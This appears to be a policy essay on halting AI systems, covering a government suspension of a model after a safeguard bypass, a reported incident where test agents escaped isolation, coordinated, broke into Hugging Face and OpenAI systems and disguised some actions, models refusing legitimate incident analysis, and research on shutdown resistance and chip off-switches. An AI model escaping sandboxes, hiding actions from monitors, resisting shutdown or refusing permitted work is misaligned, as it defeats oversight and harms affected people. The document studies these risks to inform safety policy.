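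On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies also called, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 p.m. the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without further details.

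Fable 5 was still running when the deadline passed. A formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

The order was narrower than the demand. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

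The government therefore got the full withdrawal it had demanded at 1 p.m., although its order did not require one. If Anthropic had been able to verify every customer's nationality, Fable 5 would have stayed available to Americans, including any criminals who knew the bypass. In another respect, the order was too broad. It barred foreign engineers at Anthropic from using the model they might have been needed to repair, so a halting rule should exempt the people doing the repairs.

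### What the bypass proved

In the letter, Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not give the facts behind this. Albergotti reported in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (2026) that officials also suspected a China-linked group had already accessed Mythos.

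Anthropic objected that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said that other public models could do the same, and that new releases would more or less stop if every company had to meet this standard. When Anthropic later tested other models, several weaker ones found the same flaws as Fable 5, and every model it tried could reproduce the one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, told Axios that the response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents.

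The two sides seem to have judged different things. Anthropic looked at what the bypass produced, which was minor. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not a threat because they did not reach Mythos's level. This suggests that officials were worried about what the model could do if someone took the bypass further. On Friday night they could not quickly rule that out, so a halt of a few days was defensible. The controls lasted 18 days, which is harder to justify because the government had Amazon's report and could have repeated Anthropic's comparison.

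The government's best argument is that Anthropic could have avoided the order. A source familiar with the government's thinking said the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. A short voluntary pause would have harmed the company much less than the order did. But it is hard to ask a company to pause over a threat that nobody will describe to it.

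### An export rule used as a halt

The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) identified two grounds for the order. One is a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets officials privately tell a company that it needs a licence if they see an unacceptable risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence. The Commerce Department has used similar private letters fairly regularly to control chip exports to China, according to Just Security.

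These powers suit shipments of chips better than chatbots. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog called it an "unsettled question" whether a company exports anything when a foreigner types a question and receives an answer. No court appears to have settled the question before the government lifted the controls.

Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, testified in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). Members of Congress had already asked how the Commerce Department could bypass the interagency and public notice process attached to one of the order's two grounds (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

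Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that officials also complained that Anthropic had failed to "honor" a recent executive order. But Perez notes that the order expressly did not authorise mandatory approval of new models, and did not establish who could halt one. Anthropic had told the government several times that the release was coming, and a source close to the company said nobody objected.

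In the same month, OpenAI protested but voluntarily complied with a government request to delay GPT-5.6. Together the two cases suggest that an American administration can already stop a commercial release within a day, even though Congress has not passed a law such as the AI Kill Switch Act. But it has no procedure that would show whether it had good reason to do so.

### Coming back in stages

The June order applied "until further notice", and Lutnick set no conditions for ending it. Anthropic had to negotiate to find out what would satisfy the government.

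On 26 June Lutnick let a list of organisations use Mythos 5 again. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain*, noted that the permission covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. The version with fewer safeguards therefore came back first, which is understandable because the government knew exactly who would be using it. Withholding it had also weakened the cyber capabilities of American allies, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

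The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported bypass in more than 99% of cases, but also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Anthropic reports that government researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If the old ones were already that strong, the new classifier may have added little beyond helping to end the dispute.

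Perez sees the staged return as a model that existing stop rules mostly lack. It was sensible to restore access to known users first and then to everyone, after someone outside the company had tested the repair. The terms were less sensible, because Lutnick's letter of 26 June cited Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on future releases as one reason for easing the controls. That commitment had little to do with whether the bypass still worked. If a government can attach such terms to a restart, it can use a halt to win concessions it has no legal power to demand.

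### Seven hundred agents

In early July, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. It switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability and ran them in an environment that should have isolated them from the internet and from one another.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents then attacked Hugging Face. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for ways to cheat. METR concluded that they attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored rather than to steal the answers. They reached 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took credentials and private code.

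OpenAI had several warnings. Its August technical report traces them back to 26 May, when an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and noticed instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and responders connected it to ExploitGym and the message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

On 5 July, after the agents' activity had crashed an internal service, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. This time OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service. The cyber tests resumed on 7 July. Early on 8 July, agents were back on the internet through a different flaw.

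OpenAI carried out a halt before the attack but restarted too soon. It had repaired the flaw it knew about but did not realize that its agents were cooperating. The leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or understand its importance, although other staff had seen it. Halting on 27 June might therefore have made no difference either, unless OpenAI had used the time to find out why separate agents were talking to each other.

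### Who noticed and who stopped it

Hugging Face noticed the attack first, through an automated system that uses language models to sort security signals. Several of the company's defences had picked up signals earlier, but nobody connected them while the attack was running, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). Hugging Face cut network access on Monday 13 July, and the last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC, about 58 hours after the agents first extracted data from one of its production servers.

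Hugging Face may not have been solely responsible for the stop. METR found that many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, before the network cut, and could not explain why.

When Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it still did not know whose model had attacked it. It had first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Forlini (2026) identified these models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. Fable had returned two weeks earlier with the stricter classifier, though it is unclear whether that classifier caused the refusals. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that it could run on its own machines.

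On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. At 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July, a security tool alerted OpenAI to a different attack, in which agents were breaking into OpenAI's own systems. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. Between the alert and the start of the shutdown, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to the tool that had raised the alarm. OpenAI's account does not suggest that the agents used these credentials to silence the tool, but a system trying to avoid a shutdown might have done so.

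On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored elsewhere. They called Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials and had seen the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. Perez says it took four days to trace the source, which is correct counting from Hugging Face's announcement, but it took seven days from the end of the attack.

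Outsiders have checked only part of this. OpenAI chose the dates that METR and Redwood could investigate, ending on 13 July, and excluded its own response from the investigation, so it is the only source for the times of the alert and the halt. The investigators also relied heavily on AI to read the agents' transcripts, and found that an agent had disguised some of its actions in about 7% of them. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs its monitors see. These statements could both be true if the monitors use a separate record. It would be useful to know whether they do, because anyone deciding on a halt has to trust the logs.

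### The times compared

OpenAI's halt needs its own column, because it and Hugging Face stopped different things on different days.

| Measure | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Hugging Face's defence | OpenAI's halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Under three days from release to Amazon's call | Exact time unknown; within 58 hours of the first theft of data | 11½ days from the agents' return to the internet to the alert of 19 July |
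| Decide | Less than a day from Amazon's call to the order | Unknown | Unknown; part of the 5 hours 34 minutes between alert and first stops |
| Stop | About 4 hours 40 minutes from the order | Unknown how long the network cut took | A day to block new tests; ten days to shut down the last version found |
| Identify the source | Known from the start | Seven days after the attack ended | One day after the alert |
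| Resume | 14 days for the first organisations, 19 for the public | Unknown | No restart date for the internal model |

The earlier example of a slow halt assumed 1,000 agents that each took one action a second. The real swarm was much slower. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions taken over four and a half days, or one every 22 seconds on average, and most of them failed. That count omits whatever the agents did elsewhere. At that rate, a delay of 5 hours 34 minutes would let through about 900 actions. The days before anyone recognised the attack mattered far more than the hours it took to act on an alert, though this may not hold for a faster system.

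The restart times are harder to defend. Fable 5 stayed off for 19 days over a bypass whose results weaker models could reproduce, while OpenAI's cyber tests were running again in two days after agents had seized control of an internal service. The difference came from who had to be satisfied before the restart, an outside authority in June and OpenAI itself in July, and had little to do with how dangerous each incident was.

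OpenAI has since changed its rules so that its most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, the default was to let the activity continue. OpenAI is also building a system to end a test automatically if nobody answers, and plans to specify who may halt a test and who may approve restarting it. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the estimate after learning what to look for.

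### A hosted model and a copied one

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in less than five hours. Fable 5 was a hosted service that customers could reach only through Anthropic or cooperating cloud companies, and Anthropic had too much to lose to defy the government. Neither advantage would help stop a copy held by someone who ignored the order, so a powerful model may be harder to stop than this withdrawal makes it look.

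OpenAI's agents came closer to that case. Their actions reached other companies' systems, but the model behind them still ran on OpenAI's computers, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the agents copied the model's weights elsewhere. OpenAI could therefore stop the agents at the source once it knew they were its own. Hugging Face could only close its own network, which left the agents free to attack somebody else.

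Ending a run also did not remove what the agents had left behind. On 19 July, agents using a different OpenAI model found keys and code from the earlier attack in a shared store and used them to regain administrator access.

OpenAI had trouble finding every version of the model even on its own systems. By 23 July staff had reported all work with that model family shut down. On 29 July they shut down another version that they had missed. Copies that someone had hidden on other people's machines would be much harder to find, and a search that misses one has failed. If searchers had a 95% chance of finding each copy, and the chances were independent, their chance of finding all of 50 copies would be

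0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08, or 8%

In practice, a clue that exposed one copy might expose others, and a frontier model needs expensive hardware, which limits where it can run undetected. But the remaining copies could keep making more during the search.

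## Whether a capable system would accept being switched off

OpenAI's agents apparently did not try to silence the tool that exposed them in July, but people writing rules for superintelligent AI cannot assume it would behave the same way. In a 1951 radio address, Alan Turing imagined people keeping intelligent machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Whether this would work depends partly on what the machine does when it expects to be switched off, which computer scientists and philosophers have studied formally for more than a decade.

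### Why almost any goal gives a reason to stay on

A system could resist shutdown even without a survival instinct, because being switched off would stop it from achieving its goal. Suppose a robot's only goal is to fetch coffee. It will fail if someone switches it off on the way to the café, so a robot that plans well would treat its off-switch as an obstacle. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." The same reasoning applies to a system built to cure a disease or pay suppliers. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that self-preservation is an instrumental goal, one that helps a system achieve whatever other goals it has. In this literature, words such as "goal" and "prefer" describe how a system chooses, without implying that it has feelings.

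Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, accepts that staying on helps with many individual goals but denies that this settles what a system with several goals would do. One of those goals might be to respect people's wishes, which would be a reason not to resist shutdown. The system could also have its own reasons to accept a halt that prevented a catastrophe, since a catastrophe would ruin many of the goals it might have.

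This is a good reply to the claim that resistance is inevitable. It is less useful for drafting a halting rule, which has to cover systems whose goals nobody has been able to check and emergencies that would not hinder the system's goals.

### The off-switch game

One proposed solution is to make the system unsure of what people want. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analysed a game between a person and a "robot", which stands for any AI system. The robot is considering an action whose value to the person is *U*. This value may be positive or negative. The robot is trying to do what is best for the person, but it knows only how likely each value of *U* is. It has three choices:

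- Act at once, bypassing the person. This is worth E[*U*], the average of the possible values weighted by their probabilities.
- Switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- Defer, by proposing the action and letting the person either allow it or switch the robot off.

A perfectly informed person allows the action if *U* is positive and switches the robot off if *U* is negative. The result is *U* in the first case and 0 in the second, which is always the larger of the two. Deferring is therefore worth E[max(*U*, 0)]. Since max(*U*, 0) is never less than *U* and never less than 0, its average cannot be less than the value of either alternative:

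E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0)

Deferring is strictly better if the robot thinks *U* could be either positive or negative. The robot then has a reason to keep its off-switch, because the person's decision carries information about *U*. A lightning strike would also switch the robot off, but it carries no information about *U*, so the robot would still have a reason to avoid it.

Suppose that *U* is +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1.

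Acting: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7

Deferring to a perfect overseer: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9

Now suppose the overseer blocks a fifth of the good actions and allows a fifth of the bad ones.

Deferring to this overseer: 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 + 0.1 × 0.2 × (−20) = 6.8

The robot now does better by acting without permission. With these values, it stops deferring once the overseer's error rate exceeds about 18%. This limit falls as the robot becomes more confident that the action is good, and would be only about 2% if the robot were 99% sure.

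The overseer's mistakes reduce the value of deferring by 2.2 in total, and 1.8 of that comes from blocking good actions. The robot would also stop deferring to an overseer who caught every bad action but blocked a quarter of the good ones, since deferring would be worth only 6.75. This is a problem for halting rules, because in this model the false alarms that come with a low threshold for halting give the system a reason to bypass its overseer. Keeping the first halt short would help, because a good action usually keeps most of its value if it is only delayed.

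Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognise that deference is sometimes wrong. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off. They also find that a robot will defer to an overseer whose mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise, provided the robot is uncertain enough and the overseer reliable enough. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of beliefs and human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. A superintelligent AI, however, might have the same reason to overrule any adult that the car has to overrule the toddler.

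The result can also fail in other ways. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites research showing that a system with mistaken assumptions about human rationality or values may still resist correction. A system with another source of the same information might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide whether to act. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) examines cases where the person and the system have private information. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, acknowledge that differing beliefs about the world undermine the guarantee, even if both sides want the same outcome.

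Benavoli and colleagues also identify a flaw in the common practice of training language models on people's judgments of which of two answers is better. Someone who cannot rank the answers, perhaps because one is kinder and the other more accurate, still has to choose and may choose differently next time. This inconsistency makes a rational person look unreliable and weakens the system's reason to defer. Letting people say that they cannot choose would be a simple improvement, but it would not help with a system that was justifiably more confident than its overseers.

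### Learning from interruptions

A system can also learn by trial and error to resist being switched off, without reasoning about its off-switch. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns a reward for sorting boxes indoors and a larger one for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing for the trip. The robot may learn to stay indoors, even though its owner wants the outside boxes more. By the same process, a robot could learn to disable its off-switch.

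Their remedy is to keep interruptions out of what the robot learns about its task. A robot is safely interruptible if, however often people have interrupted it, its behaviour still approaches what would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again.

Some learning methods, such as Q-learning, are already safely interruptible. Q-learning estimates the value of an action by assuming that the robot will make the best available move next, so a forced stop does not distort the estimate. Sarsa instead uses the move that actually comes next, even if it was forced, so it learns to avoid places where people intervene. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if, after an interruption, it learns from the move it would have chosen itself. They also proved that an idealised agent, able to learn any predictable environment that a computer could simulate, can be safely interruptible,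 so high intelligence does not by itself imply resistance to being switched off.

The proof holds only if the button sometimes fails. If people always interrupted the robot in a certain situation, it might never learn what to do there, so each press takes effect only with some probability, which rises towards 1 as the robot learns. For the idealised agent, the probability after *t* steps is at most 1 − 1/log(*t* + 1), or about 93% after a million steps. A warehouse operator might tolerate this during training, but an emergency halt has to work every time, so its designer would have to give up part of the guarantee.

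Orseau and Armstrong were unsure whether every learning method could be made safely interruptible. They mentioned policy search, which includes much of the reinforcement learning used on today's language models. They also noted that scheduled interruptions may need a different solution, because the system should prepare for the stop. An agent that behaves as if nobody will interrupt it has no reason to prepare. If it ran a chemical plant, it might leave the plant in a condition that made halting dangerous, even though it would not resist the halt.

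### Thornley's three theorems

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, asked whether an agent can shut down when someone presses a button, leave the button alone, and otherwise do useful work. The theorems concern an agent's preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is a set of possible futures with a probability for each. The first theorem makes six assumptions about the agent:

- Its preference between two lotteries does not depend on what else is available.
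- Its preferences are consistent, so that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C.
- It prefers a higher chance of getting the better of two lotteries.
- Moving probability between equally good outcomes makes no difference to it.
- It predicts what it would do next and judges its present options accordingly.
- It does not care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what else happens.

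From these assumptions, Thornley proves that an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will reliably try to prevent anyone from pressing it, and that one that prefers it pressed will reliably try to get someone to press it. The second behavior is also a fault, because the agent might do something alarming to get itself shut down.

This result does not apply to an agent with no preference either way, but the second theorem suggests that a useful agent will rarely lack a preference. The theorem keeps the first two assumptions and adds completeness, which means that, for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or finds them equally good. If such an agent finds X and Y equally good and prefers Z to X, it must also prefer Z to Y.

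Thornley's example is an agent that discovers between zero and five facts, in either a short life or a long one. There are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. Since the agent always prefers more facts in a life of a given length, each short life can tie with at most one long life. At most six pairs are ties, so in at least 30 pairs the agent prefers one life to the other and may therefore have a reason to interfere with the button.

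The third theorem also assumes that the agent is patient, meaning that it is willing to give something up now for more later, and that it cares only about when the shutdown comes and how much it achieves at each step. Such an agent will sometimes give something up to prevent or cause a shutdown. For example, an agent that would rather find 101 facts in the next step than 50 in this one would give up the 50 to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from finding the 101. The more patient the agent, the more it will give up. This is an unfortunate trade-off, because patience also makes an agent useful for long projects.

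Developers could train the agent to dislike tampering, which would break the sixth assumption, but Thornley doubts that this can provide real assurance. An agent penalised for blocking the button could still mislead the person holding it, build a decoy, or create copies that ignore the button. It might learn to avoid particular tricks without learning the general rule. Its aversion to tampering might also be too weak if it met an opportunity far better than any in training. *The Veto Variable* describes AI researcher Paul Christiano's more hopeful view that such training could plausibly make accepting correction a stable trait.

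Thorstad objects that the theorems leave out the request to shut down. An urgent request to stop is evidence that carrying on would be disastrous, and a system that cares about people's wishes has a further reason to comply. Thorstad compares this to his dog, which will drop something disgusting it wants to eat when told to.

Thorstad makes a related objection to a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar. The theorem assumes that a system is equally likely to have learned any set of rewards that fits its training, but real models generalise better than that. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake, for example, is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it has never seen one.

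Thorstad is right that the theorems do not prove that future systems will resist. But the comparison with the dog assumes that the system cares enough about people's wishes, which an inspector would need to establish. Thornley presents the theorems mainly as a guide for designers, who must build an agent that violates at least one of the assumptions to be sure that it will not interfere with the shutdown button.

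### Giving the stop command strict priority

Benavoli and colleagues argue that a system should put a stop command above every other goal, however much the other goals are worth. Other goals could together outweigh obedience if it were given a large but finite value, which would be the simpler approach. If obeying a stop command were worth 1,000 points and finishing a task were worth 10, the system would stop with 50 tasks left, but with 101 left it would gain 1,010 points by ignoring the command. A larger bonus for obedience only raises the number of tasks needed to outweigh it.

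An infinite bonus creates a different problem, because the system could not rank good work above bad. When nobody has ordered a stop, the system should earn the bonus by staying on and working, so every way of working would be worth infinity.

The proposed solution is to keep two scores and compare the second only when the first scores are tied. The first score is 1 if the system obeys the person's orders about shutting down and 0 if it does not. The second is the value of the system's work.

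| Order | Stop | Keep working |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down | (1, 0) | (0, 1,000,000) |
| Stay on | (0, 0) | (1, value of the work) |

The system ranks obeying an order to shut down or stay on above any amount of work, which mathematicians call a lexicographic ordering. It therefore stops when told to shut down, even if it could earn a million points by working. When told to stay on, it keeps working and can still choose the most valuable work.

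The first score has to depend on the order. If developers left the order out of the training examples, the system would learn a fixed preference for being on or off, whichever was more common in them. Benavoli and colleagues therefore recommend building in the ranking and letting the system learn only the value of the work.

They consider a stop command unusually suitable for strict priority because its meaning is fairly clear. A strict rule against killing, by contrast, might forbid a robot to drive at all, since every journey carries some risk of a fatal accident. Even a stop command requires conditions in which stopping is safe, such as having a qualified pilot who can take over from an autopilot.

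Strict priority would also need reliable authentication to keep out impostors. Uncertainty about the future is harder to handle, because a system that gave the same priority to obeying commands that might come later could sacrifice any amount of useful work for a slightly better chance of receiving one. Benavoli and colleagues leave how to implement their ordering to future research. This is a large gap, because developers do not write down a language model's preferences in a form that an engineer could reorder.

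### Other designs and what they cost

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes a system that is corrigible, meaning willing to accept correction. The system has five objectives, in order of priority: defer to people, preserve their access to the off-switch, report truthfully, limit its side effects, and do its task. The proofs depend on measuring each objective accurately, and according to the paper, agents working for hours with tools would need richer training data.

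An agent that builds other agents raises a further problem, because its successors might not share its willingness to stop. The design in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) gives an agent a reason to build successors only if they also obey shutdown commands. The design provably meets all five requirements that earlier researchers had set for corrigible agents, but the paper also describes a case in which such an agent is less corrigible than people would like. A system could therefore meet every requirement in a standard and still have a fault that the standard missed.

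Thornley's own approach is to give up completeness. Carissa Cullen, Thornley and others trained agents to have no preference between futures of different lengths. Such an agent tries to do well in whatever time it has, but has no reason to sacrifice anything for more time. According to Thorstad, the agents came close to behaving this way in simple games where they collected coins on a grid.

Thorstad objects that the design wastes opportunities. An agent that could lengthen the game and collect far more coins would do so only about half the time, however many coins were available. This would be a serious defect in many products. In a superintelligent system it may be acceptable, because an agent that would extend its life for enough coins might also resist a halt for enough coins.

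### What a standard could certify

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) found that seven current models usually complied with authorised shutdown requests, but none complied in every scenario.

A standard could certify that a particular model version had complied in a specified number of trials under specified conditions. It could also require the developer to state which design it relied on and what that design assumed, so that an independent expert could check the proof and look for evidence that the assumptions held.

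A certificate based on tests could not guarantee that the model would always be willing to stop. Thorstad cautions against predicting catastrophic resistance from tests in which little is at stake, and reassuring results from such tests call for the same caution. Further training could also change the model's behaviour, so the certificate should lapse when the developer changes the model.

Even a very good result leaves a risk when many copies are running. If a model complied in all of 3,000 trials, its true refusal rate could still be as high as 0.1% at the usual 95% confidence level. With 1,000 copies that each had a 0.1% chance of refusing, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would stop is

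0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, or 37%

Copies of the same model would probably not behave independently. They might all comply, or they might all refuse for the same reason.

It is still worth requiring systems to be willing to stop, as Microsoft's draft code of conduct would. A cooperative system can finish a payment in progress, report what is still pending and leave equipment in a safe state. People can't count on any of this if they simply cut the system off. But a halting authority should not have to depend on the system's cooperation. Perez finds that engineers have made real progress on the problem of systems resisting shutdown but have not reached a robust solution, which is why some proposals call for stopping the hardware instead, regardless of what the system prefers.

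## Off-switches in AI chips and the treaties that would rely on them

An AI system that resists shutdown still needs hardware to run on. Software can be copied almost for free and sent across borders in seconds, but the processors that train and run frontier models are scarce, expensive and very hard to make. Nvidia designs most of them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips inside them, and only ASML builds the machines that print their finest circuits, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

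A government can therefore count these chips and restrict who may buy them, as American export controls already do. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that large training runs are also hard to hide, because they take place in buildings that draw a great deal of power. An off-switch inside the chip would go further than sales controls, because even a chip that had already been sold would need regular permission to run.

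### How a chip licence works

The most detailed design comes from Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*. Each chip would contain thousands of tiny circuits called security blocks, and each block would control a small but essential part of the chip's work, such as some of its addition or the routing of its data. The licence works in six steps:

1. A block generates a nonce, a random number that it uses only once.
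2. The chip's owner sends the nonce to an authoriser, such as a regulator or a group of governments.
3. If the authoriser approves, it uses a secret key to sign a licence that is valid only for that nonce.
4. The block checks the signature with a public key built into its circuits. This key can verify a signature but cannot create one, so a thief who takes the chip apart finds no secret in it.
5. A valid licence adds to the block's usage allowance, which then falls by one with each operation.
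6. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops doing its part of the chip's work.

The chip has to stop by default because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to hardware in an unknown place that its owner has shielded and disconnected from the internet. In computer security, an attacker usually needs only one success, but here the attacker would have to disable most of the thousands of blocks on every chip without damaging the circuits beside them. Ten thousand blocks would take up only about 0.5% of an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip.

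The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers up, so nobody could restart a halted data centre without fresh licences. This would settle who authorises a restart, a question Perez found existing rules leave open. But an ordinary blackout would also reset the allowance to zero, and everyone who relied on the data centre would have to wait for the authoriser to issue new licences.

Once the allowance runs out, the chip's calculations become faulty and everything running on it fails, including harmless work. Operators would know roughly when this would happen, so they could first move essential services elsewhere or bring equipment to a safe state, but a system trying to avoid the halt would have the same notice.

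A gentler design would slow the chip instead. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) proposes continuous control through hardware the model cannot reach, on the grounds that many threats do not justify a complete shutdown. Ansari also describes a RAND scheme in which a chip drops to 1% of its performance when its licence expires. Slowing chips is safer than shutting them off for people who depend on a service, but 1% of a very large cluster may still be enough to run a dangerous model.

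When Ansari reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms in April 2026, nobody appeared to have manufactured Petrie's design or tested it against physical attack. Ansari placed off-switches among the mechanisms that still need research and development.

### How long the halt would take

Suppose that licences last 30 days and expire evenly, so that one chip in thirty needs a new licence each day. If the authoriser stops renewing them, the share of chips that have stopped after *t* days is

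*t* / 30

Half the chips stop within 15 days and all of them within 30. Shorter licences stop chips sooner, but they also make a failure of the renewal service more damaging, because a chip that receives no licence stops whatever the reason.

| Licence length | Half the chips stopped | All stopped | Chips stopped by a three-day failure of the renewal service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 15 days | 30 days | 10% |
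| 7 days | 3.5 days | 7 days | 43% |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 1 day | 100% |

Owners could protect themselves against outages by renewing early. If every chip renewed its 30-day licence with 15 days left, an outage of up to 15 days would not stop any chips. But a deliberate halt would also take at least 15 days to have any effect, and half the chips would still be running after 22 days. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a backup if the network fails.

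These licence periods are all long for an emergency. If each of the 1,000 agents in the earlier example ran on its own chip, together they would take, on average, about 1.3 billion more actions before 30-day licences expired, or 43 million before one-day licences expired. Licences would have to last one minute to match, on average, the 30-second halt in that example.

The halfway point also matters less for a finished model than for a training run. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips for training but can then run on a cluster of only a few. Stopping half the world's AI chips would badly disrupt a training run, but a finished model could move to chips with time left on their licences and keep running until the last usable licence expired.

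Even that date is uncertain, because Petrie's allowance is measured in operations rather than days. An owner who expected a halt could leave licensed chips idle but powered and use them months later. The authoriser could limit this by granting small allowances. A strict deadline would also need a trustworthy clock in the chip.

A licence is therefore too slow to be the first response to an agent already doing harm. It would be more useful against an owner who ignores an order to stop, or against stolen chips that nobody can find.

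### Which capacities are ready

Licences are one of many tools a government might use. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists 35 and rates how ready the technology is for each. It rates readiness as high for 15, medium for 12 and low for eight. A high rating means that no technical hurdle remains.

| Area | High readiness | Medium: needs significant work | Low: no working prototype |
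|---|---|---|---|
| Locating chips | Tracking shipments; periodic inspection of data centres; continuous monitoring of them | Gathering chips in declared data centres | Location tracking built into chips |
| Making chips | Watching for new factories; verifiably shutting factories down | Restricting equipment and materials; inspecting factories | Checking that new chips contain control mechanisms |
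| Using chips | Setting limits on computing; restricting use at the data centre | Setting capability thresholds; deciding which data centres to monitor; chips that can run models but not train them | Restricting use through the chip or through software; controlling consumer hardware |
| Watching developers | Mandatory reporting; outside evaluations; espionage; whistleblowers | Safety and security inspections; in-house auditors | Automated auditors |
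| Containing models | Limiting access to selected users; limiting open release | Protecting weights and algorithmic secrets | Models tied to particular hardware; models that nobody can fine-tune |
| Research | Tracking researchers; instructing models not to speed up AI research | Defining and banning dangerous research; monitoring research | None listed |

The tools that are ready mostly depend on people who know where the chips are and can get to them. Most of the tools that would work remotely, without the chip owner's cooperation, have no prototype. The grades also cover only the technology. Espionage, for example, gets a high rating, but a government could hardly build a public inspection system on it.

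Ansari is more optimistic about locating chips. A server sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is within about 1,500 kilometres of the server. Ansari considers a software version achievable in the near term, but a version that resists tampering by the owner would take longer. Ansari also cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost under $1 million over several years.

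Barnett and colleagues list separate, much less reassuring measures for emergencies. Authorities would first trace a rogue system to the machines it was running on, for instance through its internet addresses. They could slow its spread by making cloud companies, banks and online job sites check that their customers are real people, and by asking the public not to help it. Stock markets, power grids and supply chains would need circuit breakers to keep one failure from causing others.

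Barnett and colleagues suggest research into three last resorts: shutting down parts of the electricity grid, disabling electronics over a wide area with an electromagnetic pulse, and attacking infected machines with cyberweapons. They doubt that anything would work once a system had spread widely among personal computers. Some of these measures could also do as much harm as they were meant to prevent. This is a good reason to put more effort into the routine measures in the table, such as records of who bought which chips.

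### Who would decide under a treaty

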